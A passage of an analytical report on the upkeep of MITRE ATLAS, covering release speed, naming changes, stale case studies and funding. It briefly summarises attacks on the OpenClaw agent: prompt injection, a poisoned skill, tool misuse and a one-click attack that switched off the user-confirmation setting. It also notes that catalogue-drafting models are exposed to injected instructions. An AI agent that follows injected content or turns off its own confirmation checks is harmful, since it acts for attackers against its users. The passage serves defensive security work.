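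MITRE created records for all four on 6 February. Three days later, MITRE (2026) published a short report that matched the attacks to techniques and mitigations and combined them in one graph. The most common techniques were prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration.

The report also identifies design problems that fixing individual flaws would not solve. For example, OpenClaw stored all its memories the same way, without a trust level or expiry date, whether they came from its owner, a web page or a skill. This was useful to know while people were still deciding whether to install OpenClaw. Only the one-click attack has a CVE number in MITRE's records, so someone who followed only the CVE list could have missed the other three attacks.

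### What the speed may have cost

MITRE reports discovering "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but its table does not show which seven they are. At least five techniques in the table had been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE also writes that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, which seems to contradict the claim that seven are unique to OpenClaw. MITRE may have meant that the seven were new to ATLAS, or that their use against OpenClaw was new.

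The figures for the poisoned skill are confusing too. The report mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, while the ATLAS case study records 16 users in eight hours. Both could be correct. MITRE links the larger number to flaws in an API that created "a false sense of trust", which suggests O'Reilly inflated the registry's download counter to make the skill look popular. But someone who read only the report could easily think thousands of people had installed the skill.

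MITRE's wording also makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. MITRE calls the four cases "critical incidents", but ATLAS lists them all as exercises. MITRE also suggests using a technique's maturity as a rough guide to how likely attackers are to use it, and the title of Sundar's (2026) announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques the "likeliest". Four attacks that researchers chose to attempt cannot show what criminals are likely to do.

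Other parts of the report are appropriately cautious. For three techniques, including escape from the container, MITRE lists the mitigations as "Still Under Investigation" instead of offering generic advice. MITRE has since edited two of the four case studies, one in April and one in July, but the file does not show what changed.

Many older case studies also rely on one source, so slower work does not guarantee better checking. Most of the problems here are in the summary, and the individual case studies are clearer. MITRE could still publish quickly and reduce the risk by labelling a rapid report as provisional, then publishing a corrected version a month or two later.

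### Monthly releases and outside contributions

ATLAS now has monthly releases, a change that Cunningham and Dotter credit to the Secure AI project. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started the project in 2024 so that its member companies could help expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project has helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

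In 2024, a finished record could wait seven months for publication. A monthly schedule limits that wait but does not get records written sooner, so the releases in June and July still consisted largely of old attacks.

Outsiders can propose a technique, mitigation or case study through the ATLAS website, or report an attack to MITRE's separate incident-sharing service. Companies can also join the Center and work on ATLAS directly.

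According to a copy of MITRE's instructions on the ecosyste.ms page *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, the website automatically checks the format of the case studies that people upload. This saves editors some work, but a false account in the right format would pass, so someone still has to check that the attack happened as described.

Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with Secure AI. Five are banks, and four mainly sell security products or services. The others include Microsoft, Fujitsu and HCA Healthcare.

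This group is useful for finding out what large companies need. It includes no universities and no AI developers such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose products are often the targets of attacks recorded in ATLAS. Leaving them out of the editing may help ATLAS stay independent, but they are the ones who know which attacks still work.

### When names and numbers change

Frequent updates create work for everyone who has built something on ATLAS. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The word "plugin" was going out of use, but the new name also changes the meaning. The old name suggests that someone has tampered with a plugin, while the new one covers an agent that uses an uncompromised tool on an attacker's behalf. If a company labelled an alert with this technique in 2024, the label may no longer fit.

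Old names also remain in other organisations' copies. A 2024 copy from CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists AML.T0001 as "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis". MITRE has since shortened this to "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis", which readers could mistake for a reference to the company OpenAI. The number is the same in both, so searching by number is safer than searching by name.

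Changes to the file format can break software that reads it. MITRE's instructions from March 2026 include a sample program that reads the techniques from a list called "matrices". The July file has a single "matrix" instead and stores the techniques elsewhere, so the program would fail.

A failure like this is annoying but easy to notice. A program that keeps reading an old file could be worse, because it would appear to work while its information went out of date. AICSR's capture shows that MITRE put the new format in a separate folder, which reduces the risk of an obvious failure but may increase the risk that programs keep reading old files.

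ATT&CK users know the same problem well. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) explain in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools typically stay tied to the version of ATT&CK that was current when they were built. Their centre offers ATT&CK Sync, a program that helps organisations bring version updates into their own systems. MITRE has put a copy among the ATLAS software on GitHub. ATLAS users may need this help even more, since they now have 12 releases a year to follow instead of two.

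### The link that now leads to the wrong tactic

In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two and reused its number, TA0005, for one of the new tactics. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), that number now refers to Stealth, which covers hiding from security tools that are still running. Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or interfering with those tools, got a new number, TA0112.

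The undivided Defense Evasion tactic in the July ATLAS file still refers to TA0005 in ATT&CK. The link works but now leads to Stealth, so a program that used it to translate ATLAS into ATT&CK would label every Defense Evasion technique as Stealth.

This would be wrong for some attacks. In the one-click attack on OpenClaw, the attacker turned off the setting that prompts users to confirm actions. MITRE classed changes of this kind as Defense Evasion in its OpenClaw report, but they fit Defense Impairment much better than Stealth. A defender would look for a changed setting under Defense Impairment, but for disguised activity under Stealth.

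ATLAS could copy the split, but that would also break older ATLAS mappings. It would be quicker to replace the tactic's single reference with one for each technique. MITRE would have to choose each reference individually, and Positive Technologies notes that some ATT&CK techniques belong to both new tactics.

ATT&CK handles other changes more carefully. MITRE marks an entry as "revoked" if another entry replaces it and as "deprecated" if it is retired without a replacement. For example, in the part of ATT&CK that covers industrial equipment, "Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials" replaced an older technique called "Default Credentials", and the release notes link the two. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable list of changes.

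Maintainers can restore a deprecated entry, which is a good reason to keep old entries and mark them clearly instead of deleting them. In October 2026, MITRE restored an ATT&CK technique, absent since version 11, for delivering malicious phone apps.

### Attacks that no longer work

An entry can also become misleading if nobody updates it. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini and fixed the flaw before MITRE created its record of the attack in April 2025. MITRE notes the fix at the end of the summary and adds that Google may have started filtering the data in web addresses.

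Other case studies have similar notes, but there is no standard field for whether an attack still works. The amount of information varies a lot:

- For Claude Code, MITRE gives the version that fixed the problem and the date of its release.
- For an attack on a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, MITRE explains that the researchers' prompts no longer work but that others might.
- For Slack AI, the summary does not mention a fix or any response from the company.
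- For the false bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot, MITRE quotes a statement from August 2024 that Microsoft was investigating, with nothing about the outcome.

Notes in a record can go out of date. In the LLMjacking record, MITRE warns that the attack is "ongoing and evolving" as of April 2025. MITRE edited the record that December but left the date in the warning unchanged, so readers cannot tell whether anyone had rechecked the attack's status.

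MITRE has good reason to keep old cases. A fix usually stops only one version of an attack, and the technique may still work against other products. Someone building a new chatbot can learn from the Bard case even though Bard no longer exists. But a security team deciding what to test needs to know which attacks are still possible.

The maturity label does not indicate whether an attack still works, because a Realized technique would keep that label even if every current system could resist it. A simple improvement would be to add two fields to each case study, one for whether the attack still works (yes, no or unknown) and one for the date when someone last checked. Many entries would probably be marked "unknown", but that would be more informative than leaving the status out.

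Secondary guides add a further delay. The training organisation EC-Council published *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* on 19 August 2026 with counts of 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The July file already had 68 and 37, so the guide missed a sixth of the case studies, including EchoLeak.

### Could AI do more of the work?

A language model could draft a case study from a security company's blog post in minutes. People would probably need to check the draft, given the errors in the December 2025 study that relied on GPT-4o. ENISA's experts do this kind of checking when AI has processed data for the agency's threat landscape.

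Drafting probably does not cause most of the delay, either. When MITRE made OpenClaw a priority, it wrote four case studies within days. It took more than a year to add EchoLeak, although the discoverers had published their research. The difference seems to come from MITRE's priorities and staffing. Faster drafting would not help much if the drafts then waited for an editor.

Automatic extraction is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection when the model reads reports from untrusted sources. An attacker could corrupt the catalogue by hiding instructions in a web page. Even ATLAS is risky for a model to read, because several of its case studies quote malicious prompts in full. A drafting system should therefore be able to suggest changes but not publish them.

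Maintenance may be a better job for AI than writing new records. For each old case, a model could search for news of a fix and show the evidence to an editor. A short script could find some errors without AI, such as records with a creation date earlier than their attack, or links to ATT&CK entries that have changed.

### Knowledge graphs and broader categories

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "this case study uses this technique". MITRE has built one for ATLAS, and Cunningham and Dotter describe it as an interactive way to explore and query the data. An AI agent uses the graph to answer questions about ATLAS, and MITRE has put the agent's code on GitHub.

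Such a graph should make changes easier to manage. If MITRE divided Defense Evasion, for instance, an editor could list every case study that uses the tactic and review each one. The July data file already has the necessary links. But a graph contains only what people put into it, so it would not have made the EchoLeak record appear any sooner. Cunningham and Dotter do not report how much time it saves.

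Another possibility is to use broader categories, and there is fairly good evidence that these need fewer changes. ATLAS has as many tactics now as in 2021, while its number of techniques has more than tripled. ENISA's asset categories have also lasted better than the assets in them. Guru and colleagues could fit a year of malicious activity by Claude users into existing ATT&CK techniques.

Broad categories provide less specific guidance. "Attacker misuses a component" would probably never need renaming, but readers could not learn from it what to look for. Even a broad category may change, as Defense Evasion did when it was divided.

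It may be best for MITRE to publish new case studies and corrections every month, but to rename techniques, change tactics or alter the file format only once or twice a year, with advance notice. ATT&CK already works roughly like this. Users would get new evidence quickly without having to rebuild their mappings each month. MITRE could still publish an urgent new technique early, since adding one does not break existing links.

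### Who pays for upkeep

Anyone can use ATLAS for free, including companies that contribute nothing. Sundar describes the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs Secure AI, as working with private companies and US government organisations. Cunningham and Dotter do not give a budget or the number of staff who edit ATLAS, so it is hard to know how well ATLAS would survive losing a major supporter. They describe Secure AI as a lasting commitment, with more work planned for 2026.

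Some of the work comes from companies that sell security products. Zenity helped write the first agent techniques in ATLAS and contributed to its first update of 2026. It also maintains its own open-source matrix of attacks on agents and promotes ATLAS as a practical resource for companies that use agents. Its expertise is valuable, and ATLAS would probably have covered agents later without it. However, a company that sells protection for agents benefits when a well-known catalogue covers agents more prominently.

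Contributors also have more incentive to add new records than to maintain old ones. A security company gets publicity when MITRE adds an attack that its researchers discovered, but very little for confirming that a two-year-old attack no longer works or correcting a link to ATT&CK. Contributions alone are therefore unlikely to keep the older records accurate, and MITRE probably needs paid editors for that.

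Government funding does not remove the problem. NIST can publish without help from vendors, but three of the five people who wrote its 2026 draft work elsewhere, which may be one reason for the long gaps between editions.

In February, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support the sustainability and integrity of ATT&CK. ATLAS would benefit from a similar council, especially if it included people who use the catalogue but have nothing to sell.

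MITRE is also taking on more catalogues. In the first half of 2026 it announced two, one on attacks against embedded systems such as robots and industrial equipment and one on financial fraud, according to the *MITRE* page on iThome, a Taiwanese news site. Each will need updates and corrections for as long as people use it.
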